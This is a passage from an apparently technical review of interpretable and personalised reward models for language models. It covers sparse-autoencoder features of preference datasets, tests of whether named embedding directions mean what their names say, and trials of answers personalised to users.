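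The reversals matter to developers who mix datasets. If jokes gain ten points in one dataset and lose ten in another of equal size, a reward model trained on both may learn to ignore jokes, just as it would if two groups of users had opposite preferences. Or it might use cues in the prompts to distinguish the datasets, and reward jokes only in answers to questions that look like Reddit posts.

### Votes against refusals

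The largest effect in LMArena is against refusals. After controlling for length, an answer that refuses wins about 35% of the time against one that doesn't. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for this feature, they found answers that declined toxic requests and lost to answers that complied. The voters had usually written those requests themselves, so their votes are unsurprising, but a reward model trained on them learns to score refusals lower.

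The feature's name is again only approximate. It is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of the dataset, so at least 45% of the active pairs contain no explicit refusal.

The researchers then flipped the recorded choice in up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values, where the name fits best, and trained a reward model on the corrected data. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The paper reports this gain of 37 percentage points as "+37%". Chance is 25%, so the original model had systematically favoured unsafe answers. Scores on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

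The corrected model is still not safe. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), eight open reward models scored between 82% and 98% on the same safety questions. The experiment also doesn't include a comparison with a simpler method. A developer could have a language model find the refusals and then flip or delete those pairs, without an autoencoder. WIMHF contributed the discovery that refusals were a problem, which a developer would otherwise have had to suspect in advance.

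Because LMArena also ranks chatbots, Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the 1,000 flipped votes. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, which derives ratings from wins and losses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 66%.

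### A feature can predict choices without causing them

In Community Alignment, answers that bring up environmental sustainability win only about a third of the time. Sustainability often came up in this dataset where nobody had asked about it, and the annotators probably disliked these answers because they were off topic. In one example, someone asks how to build a website as a beginner, and the losing answer opens with the environmental impact of having one. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

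The regression can't separate the two explanations because it controls only for length. It also handles features one at a time, so features that occur together can each get credit for the same effect. In Community Alignment, the large penalties for paragraphs and for prose without an outline (−48 and −35) may be largely one preference counted twice. To establish a cause, researchers would have to write two versions of an answer that differ only in the quality being studied and let people choose between them.

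Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features are only correlated with choices, but point out that a reward model learns correlations too. A reward model trained on these data could penalise sustainability in an answer about recycling. Annotators in HH-RLHF disliked evasive answers, and a model trained on their choices might learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it is warranted.

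### Asking a language model for the principles

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues proposed before WIMHF, looks for the reasons behind preferences without decomposing vectors. A language model reads individual preference pairs and suggests principles that could explain the choices. The method groups similar suggestions, tests them by having a model annotate which answer fits each one, and returns a short ranked list. Because it uses the choices from the start, it describes only expressed preferences and can't reveal qualities that vary across a dataset's answers but that annotators are indifferent to.

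Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on five datasets. In regressions run separately for each method, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were significant, compared with 28 of the other method's 50 principles. When both sets were in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. On PKU-SafeRLHF, though, 8 principles were significant in the joint regression, compared with 4 WIMHF features. The principles tended to be general, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and on LMArena none covered voters' dislike of refusals or their preference for headings and bold text.

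The comparison was not quite even, because WIMHF could score well with a feature whose written description was wrong. Its values came straight from the autoencoder, while the values for each principle came from a language model that applied the principle's wording. The researchers consider the two methods complementary, since both contributed to the joint regression.

### Autoencoders inside a reward model

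WIMHF describes a dataset. SARM (Zhang, Shi and colleagues) and *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead put a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model, so that a developer can trace a score to particular features.

| | SARM | SparseRM |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the autoencoder | Trained by the researchers on about a billion tokens of web text | Public autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models |
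| Features used for scoring | 65,536 in the largest version, of which 192 are active per answer | 256 directions selected with the help of preference pairs |
| Trained on preference pairs | The language model's layers below the autoencoder, and one weight per feature | A small network that reads the 256 values |
| Frozen | The autoencoder | The language model and the autoencoder |

SARM cuts a language model off at its middle layer and feeds the state at the end of the answer into the autoencoder. The reward is the sum of each feature's activation multiplied by its weight, so every contribution is visible, although each score still has 192 of them. GPT-4o names the features from texts that activate them. Features described as calculations and programming or as ethical considerations have positive weights, while those described as offensive language or harmful advice have negative ones. Unlike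 WIMHF's feature names, these have not been tested on held-out examples, and some seem imprecise. The texts for ethical considerations include an ordinary closing line that offers further help, and those for offensive language include a mild joke about a bartender.

The largest version of SARM scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's ordinary reward model, which is built on a full Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang, Shi and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, but the two models differ in more than the autoencoder, and the paper doesn't test an ordinary reward head on the same shortened model. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowers the score to 68.4. This shows that the trained features are better than random ones, but not whether using features at all raises or lowers accuracy.

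SARM also lets developers change one preference at a time. The researchers found the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety questions went up, while those for all other answers barely changed. They don't report whether this improved the model's choices between answers.

SparseRM includes the missing baseline. It counts how often each feature is active in chosen and rejected answers, then keeps the 128 features most associated with chosen answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. Each feature has a direction in the model's internal space. SparseRM projects an answer onto these 256 directions and passes the results to a small network trained on about 1,000 preference pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on two safety datasets and one truthfulness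 dataset.

| What the small network reads | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Projections onto selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The selected directions are almost as accurate as the full state, but random directions are only 1.4 to 2.9 points less accurate than the selected ones. Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on finding meaningful axes, as was also the case with the random heads in the test of principal components. The actual sparse activations do no better than random directions on SafeRLHF and only slightly better on the other two datasets.

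Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more robust. Filtering an assistant's training data with the sparse reward model gave results 0.3 to 1.2 points better than filtering with the full-state model. The sparse model's scores are harder to trace than SARM's, because the small network mixes the 256 values instead of giving each a fixed weight. For TruthfulQA, four of the ten leading features seemed related to judging whether a statement is correct. Their descriptions were untrue remarks, disagreement, joking and, less obviously, concluding statements.

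### Do the same features come back?

If a feature is a real property of the data, retraining the autoencoder should recover it. Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF from different random starts and matched each feature to the one in the other run with the most similar description. They publish five matched pairs, which look alike, but give no overall match rate. Several features learned from HH-RLHF also concern refusing or asking for clarification, so a similar description is easy to find even if the underlying features differ.

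In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) applied a much stricter test to autoencoders trained on language models' internal activations. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. An algorithm paired the features one to one in two ways, by the directions that detect them and by the directions that rebuild the input. A feature counted as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

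| Training tokens | Both pairings agree, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Both pairings agree, ReLU | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

WIMHF uses BatchTopK sparsity. The smaller runs were already close to the large one by most other measures, including how well they reconstructed their input, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that a network has found reproducible features. Matched features can also respond to different things even when the two pairings agree on the match. In one such match, with a moderate cosine, the feature from the small run responded to words about cancer and disease, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

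These rates may even be too high. Two of the three matches published as examples have the same index number in both runs, which is unlikely among thousands of features unless the networks started from the same random values. On the other hand, the study doesn't report how well two runs on 500 million tokens would match, so it can't separate the effect of less data from ordinary variation between runs.

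Earlier studies that Ghosh and colleagues review did vary the random start. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn substantially different features, while Lan and colleagues found that the spaces these features span are similar. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) report that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that reappear across runs. This resembles the rotation problem in a shared reward basis, where the data determine a space but not its axes.

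WIMHF may be more stable than these networks because it learns only 32 features instead of thousands. To test this, one could train it on each dataset from many random starts, match the features one to one across runs, and count how many keep both their direction and the sign of their effect on choices.

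## Checks on whether the dimensions have nameable meanings

Researchers can give a direction the wrong name even when their method finds it in every run. Suppose they call a direction in embedding space "brevity". If the name is right, short answers should score higher on it than long ones on new prompts, whatever else differs between them. Researchers have four main ways to check this.

| Check | What the researcher does | How a wrong name can pass |
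|---|---|---|
| Withheld labels | Compares the direction's scores with ratings of brevity that the method never used | The short answers are also blunt, and the direction responds to bluntness |
| Extreme answers | Asks a language model or a person what separates the highest-scoring answers from the lowest | The extremes of almost any direction have something in common |
| Concept direction | Averages the embedding differences between texts written to be short and texts written to be long, then measures the angle to the direction | The texts also differ in other ways |
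| Intervention | Shortens an answer, keeps the rest as it was, and sees whether the score rises | The rewriting changes other qualities too |

Comparing the dimensions with withheld attribute labels is the most direct check, but these methods are meant to work without such labels. A dimension may also match one label only because that label resembles another, so researchers have to test other names too. In Luo and colleagues' test, for example, the principal component that best matched humour also tied for the best match with user-friendliness.

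With artificial data, researchers know the right labels from the start. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, yet their reconstructions captured 71% of the variance. WIMHF has an easier task because it looks for only 32 features in a space of 1,536 dimensions.

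### Naming an axis from its extremes

Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to name the axes that PReF learned from their Attributes dataset. They had built preferences over seven qualities into that dataset, so they knew which names to look for. They scored every answer on the learned basis functions and computed the principal components of those scores. GPT-4 then read the answers that scored highest and lowest on each component and described the property that best separated them. A second prompt shortened each description to a phrase of the form "X vs. Y".

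The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which match two of the planted qualities. Shenfeld and colleagues say they recovered some of the axes, but don't give a recovery rate.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o wrote the answers under instructions to show particular traits, so they differ along those traits regardless of which answers anyone preferred. Ordinary principal components of the answers' embeddings might have received the same labels. The prompt also told GPT-4 that a criterion existed and asked what it was, without offering "no pattern" as an answer. Labelling a few random directions in the same way would have shown how readily GPT-4 produces such names.

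*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) examined the embeddings of an older language model. Annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a direction. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the annotators found one in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The patterns were therefore real, but they weren't evidence that the model used those directions for anything.

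Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of the embedding space and to the narrow range of sentences in any one text dataset. A direction can seem to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another, so they recommend testing a name on several datasets. For a preference axis, this would mean choosing a name based on the answers in one dataset and checking it against the answers in another.

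Automated checks, in which a language model predicts from a feature's description which texts activate it, have the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at or kept close to random values. The trained networks scored 0.90 and the restricted ones 0.87. One restricted version is only partly random, because it lets a direction move until its cosine with its random start falls to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned component of 0.6. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for features from trained language models and from models with random weights.

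Two studies of language models' internal features show how people can test names more strictly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) asked annotators to rate labels without knowing their source, and included plausible wrong labels as distractors. Machine-written labels averaged 3.98 and human-written ones 3.50, both far above the distractors. In *ICA Lens* (2026), a second expert tested 127 names on new prompts and found 121 supported and six partly supported. This expert often made the name more precise, for example by changing "gaming language" to "video-game discourse". However, the first expert had already marked these 127 names as high-confidence, and the second saw each name before judging it.

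### Measuring the angle to a named concept

Eldagla and colleagues made directions for eleven concepts to test the population direction they had fitted to 941 annotators in Community Alignment. They used the same method as for their simulated personas, this time with about 50 pairs of contrasting answers per concept, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then measured the cosine between each concept direction and the population direction, and compared the result with the cosines of 10,000 random directions.

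A second model also wrote texts for six of the concepts, using the same prompts. The last column of the table gives the cosine between the two models' directions for each of these concepts.

| Concept | Cosine with the population direction | Cosine with the existing reward model's direction | Agreement between the two writing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.252 | 0.758 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.494 | – |
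| Fluency | 0.062 | −0.042 | 0.775 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.408 | 0.831 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.362 | 0.930 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.394 | −0.248 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.457 | – |
| Sycophancy | −0.032 | −0.401 | – |
| Safety | 0.030 | 0.424 | – |
| Values | 0.030 | 0.444 | – |
| Creativity | −0.022 | −0.383 | 0.953 |

The first seven concepts beat the random baseline. That baseline is easy to beat, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction rarely has a cosine above about 0.03 with any given direction. A better control flipped the recorded choice in a random half of the pairs and refitted the direction. None of the concepts then beat the baseline, so the alignment comes from people's choices.

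But even the best match on the list of concepts, confidence, aligns only weakly with the real population direction. Its cosine of 0.077 means that it accounts for 0.6% of the direction's squared length. The method can find a named direction when one dominates the data. When the researchers planted a preference for fluency, the fitted direction had a cosine of at least 0.98 with it.

The concepts also overlap, so the seven successes amount to fewer than seven separate findings. Eldagla and colleagues measure the overlap with the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values. For eleven directions, it ranges from 1, if they all lie along the same line, to 11, if they are perpendicular and equal in length. Here it was 3.48. The directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, so an axis that matches one will almost always match the other.

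Nearly all the concepts have a sizeable cosine with the existing reward model's direction, which may explain some of the population direction's alignment with them. But when Eldagla and colleagues removed the component along the reward model's direction, every concept kept at least half of its alignment, and five still beat the baseline. The cosine for confidence fell only from 0.077 to 0.070. These results suggest that most of the alignment is not inherited from the reward model, contrary to the researchers' conclusion.

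The choice of writing model matters more. The two models' directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.667. For repetition, the directions were partly opposite, although both sets of texts looked correct. Sampling noise can't explain this, because directions from two halves of one model's texts had a cosine of at least 0.85. Perhaps one model's repetitive texts were also longer, or differed from its other texts in some way that the second model's did not. Leaving out repetition raises the average cosine between the two models' directions to 0.85, but even that is low for measuring the small cosines between concepts and the population direction. For example, diversity has a cosine of 0.06 with the population direction when Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the texts. A second diversity direction that has a cosine of 0.83 with the first could have a cosine anywhere from −0.51 to 0.60 with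 the population direction. When the second model wrote the texts, diversity fell below the random baseline.

### One ranking, two names

Two directions can also differ greatly and still make similar predictions. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a population direction to each of two halves of the annotators. The two directions predicted choices about equally well, and their scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, but the cosine between them was only 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees.

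The two measures differ because a cosine treats every dimension of the embedding alike, while the scores depend on how answers vary. If a and b are two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors, then

cosine = a·b / (|a| |b|),

correlation of scores = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb).

The two are equal if answers vary by the same amount in every direction. Real answers don't, and their qualities are often correlated. Suppose the shorter answers in a dataset are usually less polite. The table shows four pairs of answers, with the differences between the first and second answer in each pair and the score gaps along two directions.

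| Pair | Difference in brevity | Difference in politeness | Score gap along a = (1, 0) | Score gap along b = (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Directions a and b are perpendicular (cosine 0), but they pick the same winner in every pair, and their score gaps correlate at 0.97. A researcher would call a "likes brevity" and b "dislikes politeness". The difference between these names matters only for a pair in which the shorter answer isn't also the less polite one. For example, if two answers are equally long but one is ruder, a gives a tie and b favours the ruder one.

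Something similar could produce the figures of 0.37 and 0.92. Suppose 37% of each direction's squared length lies along a line that the two halves share, and the rest lies along lines found in only one half. The cosine is then 0.37. If the variance of answers along the shared line is about 20 times the variance along the others, the scores correlate at 0.92. The unshared 63% would then have little effect on each direction's rankings, but it would still affect the direction's angle to every named concept.

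Small cosines are therefore hard to interpret. In Community Alignment, a population direction fitted to 200 annotators had a cosine of only 0.05 with the existing reward model's direction, yet scores along the two directions correlated at 0.75. A concept with a cosine of 0.06 might explain much of the ranking or almost none of it. Correlating the concept direction's scores with the population direction's scores on the same held-out pairs would be more informative. Even this could not separate brevity from rudeness in the example. Researchers would need pairs in which one quality varies without the other, which they can create by rewriting answers.

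### Changing one quality at a time

Results from *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, give another reason to intervene. Linear attribution scores each part of a model by its contribution along the reward direction. On two production reward models, these scores did not predict each part's causal effect.

Changing only one quality of a text is hard because a language model asked to do so usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much an opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be close to zero.

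One review that began with a vowel and contained typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would make an opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points. Reber and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero.

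Double rewriting works if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the change and their effect on the reward is additive. Length may not meet the first condition, since shortening an answer tends to remove content and lengthening it tends to add some. There is also no objective test of whether a rewrite changed the intended quality, so someone has to read the rewrites. On several leading reward models, comparing average scores gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

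*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used rewritten answers to test names that a language model had proposed. The language model received two answers, along with which one a reward model had scored higher, and named three behaviours that might explain the gap. Another model then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. A name passed if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score. Requiring both guards against a rewriter that improves every answer it edits, because those improvements would also push up the score after a removal.

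The researchers tested names for 300 pairs on each of three reward models. The table gives the range of results.

| Source of the names | Score rises when the behaviour is added | Score falls when it is removed | Both | Name predicts which answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from a fixed list | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o, in its own words | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% | 75–79% |
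| Smaller models trained on the results of such tests | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% | 82–92% |

The names GPT-4o proposed predicted the higher-scoring answer about three quarters of the time, but only a little over a third of them passed the rewriting test. Some failures may be due to errors in the rewriting. Still, a name can correctly describe the difference between two answers without describing what the reward model responds to. Training on test results raised the pass rate, but at least half of the names still failed.

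To check whether the names were also useful, He and colleagues picked out six suspicious preferences, such as one for padding, and rewrote rejected answers to include the preferred features. They then retrained the reward models to still prefer the better answers. One model's accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so using the names added only 2.5 percentage points. For the other two models, it added 3.1 and 0.4 points.

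Both studies tested whole reward models. To test a hidden dimension, researchers could rewrite answers to be shorter, score both versions on every axis, and check that the score on the "brevity" axis changes far more than the others. *BiasReducer* (2026) reserves one coordinate of a sparse autoencoder for each attribute on a list and uses controlled rewrites during training to set the coordinate's direction. The names are therefore better supported, but the researchers have to choose the attributes in advance.

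### Names that users can edit

Names can also let people correct what a model has inferred about them. Wojtowicz and colleagues developed a method for this in July 2026. A language model reads pairs of options and lists reasons for choosing each one. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions with named ends, then compares options along each dimension. Regression then finds the embedding direction that best reproduces these comparisons. The language model supplies the attribute labels, but it also discovers which attributes to label.

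The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Each participant made 20 choices. Two of the three groups also saw three inferences with each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One of these groups could keep or remove each inference, and the other could move it to any of five levels, which in the film study ranged from dislike to strong liking.

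Their responses enter the model as a starting guess. If θ lists a person's weights on the ten dimensions and θ̄ is the rescaled average of their edited inferences, the fitted weights minimise

−Σ log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ̄|².

μ sets how much weight the model gives the edits relative to the choices. The researchers fixed its value for the live experiment and later used other participants' data to find better settings. The table shows how many percentage points the edits added to accuracy on held-out choices, compared with the same named dimensions without edits.

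| How participants could edit | Dilemmas, live settings | Dilemmas, tuned settings | Films, live settings | Films, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +1.8 | +4.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Choose a level | +1.1 | +2.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 |

The gain of 1.8 points and the three tuned gains are statistically significant. Edits can therefore improve predictions, but a developer would first need a pilot study to decide how much weight to give them. The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

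Even without edits, the named dimensions predicted choices 6.8 to 8.1 points better than ten random directions in the group that saw no inferences. They also did better than ten principal components on dilemmas and about as well on films, so making the dimensions readable did not reduce accuracy.

People's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. In all four cases, participants preferred the summary of their tastes that included their edits. In the film study, those who could keep or remove inferences clearly preferred it, by 1.07 points on a six-point scale, although their edits had not improved predictions. This is unsurprising, since they had just approved many of the statements behind that summary.

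Wojtowicz and colleagues also found 15 dimensions for AI answers, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but didn't ask anyone to edit inferences about them. These dimensions account for only 6% of the variance between answers, compared with 15 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines, and they overlap more with one another. One of them is sustainability. Movva and colleagues found that annotators disliked this theme in Community Alignment, which seems to be where these answers came from. The two methods may have found it independently, but the match only confirms that the answers differ in this respect, not that anyone's choices depended on it.

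## Trials that generate answers for new users

A developer can personalise an assistant without knowing what the hidden dimensions mean, as long as people like the answers. A reward model that predicts choices well doesn't guarantee this, because it makes those predictions by comparing two answers that already exist. When a developer uses the same model to generate an answer, they search for one with a high score, and the highest score may belong to an answer that the model overrates.

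Shenfeld and colleagues used PReF to generate answers for new users and tested the results on volunteers. Later trials of learned reward bases have mostly used simulated users.

### Choosing the next question

When a newcomer arrives, PReF has already learned its basis functions from other users' choices, and only the newcomer's weights w are unknown. Take the newcomer from the earlier example, whose only choice so far is the blunt answer about freezing rice, with score gaps of 0.6 for brevity and −0.6 for politeness. After every choice, PReF refits w to maximise

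Σ log σ(w·d) − (β/2)|w|²,

where the sum runs over the newcomer's choices, d lists the score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward large weights instead.) With β = 0.1, the first choice gives w = (1.18, −1.18).

Many other weights would explain that choice almost as well. To measure this uncertainty, PReF computes the Hessian matrix

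H = Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ + βI,

where p is the probability that the current weights give to a recorded choice. H describes how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from their current values. Where H is small, the weights could change a lot without contradicting anything the newcomer has chosen. Predictable choices add little to H, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5.

PReF then selects the pair with the largest value of √(dᵀH⁻¹d) for the next question. This value is proportional to the largest error that the current weights could plausibly make in the pair's score gap. The theoretical bound on that error is loose and includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of basis functions, but this factor is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which pair is selected. The table applies the rule to three possible questions.

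| Possible next pair | Score gaps (brevity, politeness) | Uncertainty before the rice choice | Uncertainty after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and blunt against long and polite | (0.6, −0.6) | 2.68 | 1.84 |
| Equally long, one politer | (0, 0.85) | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Short and polite against long and blunt | (0.6, 0.6) | 2.68 | 2.68 |

The last pair is the best next question because it separates two kinds of user who would both have picked the blunt answer about rice. A user who cares only about brevity would pick the short, polite answer, while one who cares only about avoiding politeness would pick the long, blunt one. PReF can also have a language model write a suitable pair by steering it towards opposite ends of the direction in which the weights are least certain.

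With the rule, simulated users answered 15 questions instead of more than 40. Nobody has measured whether it saves real people as many, because every volunteer in the human trial got questions chosen by the rule.

A comparison that reveals a user's preferences can also be unpleasant, because few people want to read a long, blunt answer. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measures this drawback in simulated tutoring sessions. A student asks 24 questions, and the system answers each one in two of six teaching styles and records which answer the student prefers. The regret for a question is the total amount by which the two answers fall short of the best one available. If the best is worth 0.9 and the student sees answers worth 0.8 and 0.5, the regret is 0.5. The paper's method starts each student from a prior learned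 in earlier students' sessions. It removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable regret from showing random pairs, a little over half of what a linear model fitted to each student in hindsight could remove.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no shared basis. It generates 20 or 40 answers to a single prompt, then repeatedly shows the user their current favourite next to the answer that could still beat it by the most. The method assumes that people never choose carelessly, so after each choice it discards every reward direction that contradicts it. This makes the search fast, but one careless choice can eliminate the right direction. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices.

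### From weights to answers

The simplest way to use a new user's weights is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers and the system returns the one that scores highest under those weights. This works with any language model, but the result can be no better than the best of the N answers. Guided decoding raises the probability of words that are likely to lead to a higher score as the model writes. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a developer can prepare guidance for each basis function once, then combine it using each user's weights without retraining.

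*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) retrains the language model for each user. It repeatedly samples answers, ranks them with the personal reward and fine-tunes the model on the ranking. One advantage is that the user's choices can stay on their own device.

Barreto and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling with 500 simulated users. They fitted a personal reward to 30 of each user's choices, then used the personal and shared rewards to select answers from the same pool of up to 40. The simulated users preferred the answer selected with the personal reward more often, and its share of wins grew with the size of the pool. Because the pool was the same for both rewards, the difference must come from how they scored the answers.

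### PReF's trial with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, although their chart of individual results covers only 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each saw 30 prompts with two answers and could pick either answer or neither. PReF chose the first 15 questions and used the volunteer's choices to fit their weights. The other 15 used random prompts to test the result, and each paired a GPT-4o answer with a personalised version of it. The volunteers didn't know the task had two parts.

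The basis came from the 84 simulated users in the Attributes dataset, so no human choices had shaped it. The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they generated a large pool of revisions of each original answer. The instructions for each revision named random traits, such as concise and confident. The instructions for both the original and the revisions asked for a single paragraph, which limited differences in length. The personalised answer was the revision that scored highest with the volunteer's weights.

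Volunteers preferred the personalised answer in 67% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6%. If the 420 test comparisons had been independent, the interval would have been about half as wide. It is probably wider because volunteers differed from one another. Some preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the few traits in their basis may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about.

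These volunteers evidently liked the revised answers, but the trial doesn't show that fitting the answers to each person was necessary. The original was a first draft, while the personalised answer was selected from many revisions, so it might appeal to most readers. The volunteers also had similar backgrounds. If most young researchers like concise, confident answers, one set of average weights would have suited nearly all of them. Three other comparisons would separate these explanations.

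| Answer to compare with the personalised one | What a win for the personalised answer would show |
|---|---|
| A revision picked at random | Choosing by score helps, beyond the effect of revising |
| The revision that scores highest with the volunteers' average weights | Individual weights add something to shared taste |
| The revision that scores highest with another volunteer's weights | It matters whose weights the system uses |

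Eldagla and colleagues used a comparison of the last kind when predicting real annotators' choices, and found no advantage for a person's own direction.

An assistant can win such a trial without learning about the people in it. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred a personalised assistant's answers to those of an ordinary one in 62% of comparisons, even though the personalised assistant had learned from synthetic personas rather than from the participants.

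### Language models as judges

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a trial on their simulated version of PRISM. A language model replaced the participants because the participants' own choices overlap too little for PReF, and because the trial needed judgments of answers they had never seen.

PReF used guided decoding to steer a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge preferred its answers to unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five simulated choices from a new user, and 80.2% after ten. When the model instead followed instructions that participants had written for themselves, its answers won 61.9% of the time.

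Much of PReF's lead over the written instructions may not come from fitting individual users. Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF's win rate on PRISM was around 10% higher than that of a single shared reward trained on the same data. This puts the shared reward at roughly 67 to 73%, already ahead of the written instructions. Both rewards were trained on about 110,000 choices made by a language model playing the participants, so they could learn which responses such a judge tends to choose in general. The model that followed the written instructions had no comparable training.

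An automated judge is also a doubtful substitute for the user. In the *PRISM-X* study, GPT-4o usually failed to identify which model a returning participant liked best. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between human ratings of personalised answers and the scores of trained reward models, and similar results for the stronger language-model judges. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and the paper concludes that the user should ideally be the judge.

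Puech and colleagues' judge did better, agreeing with two of the researchers on 74.0% and 73.0% of 204 comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 69.6%. But the judge and both researchers were using a written description to predict what a student would prefer. Their agreement shows that the judge interprets a profile about as well as an outsider does, but it doesn't show that either would match a real student's choices.

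Lee, Kweon and colleagues used a fairer comparison in their trial on PRISM. GPT-5 mini generated eight answers to each prompt in different styles, and each reward model selected one. GPT-5.1 then used the participant's profile to compare each personal reward's selection with the shared reward's. The researchers' method did best in every group of users. However, they report win rates only relative to the lowest win rate in the comparison, so the results don't show whether any personal reward beat the shared one.

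### Past choices or a profile in the prompt

A developer could also skip the reward basis and put a newcomer's past choices directly into the prompt. Barreto and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Given ten choices from a simulated user, both models predicted further choices no better than chance, while a learned basis was right about 70% of the time. The task was odd for a general-purpose model, because the simulated users had arbitrary tastes for features such as the number of adverbs. Both models also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Thonet and colleagues tested a similar baseline, with all of a user's training choices in the prompt, and report that their fitted weights performed best overall. They also used simulated users, and their language models were small.

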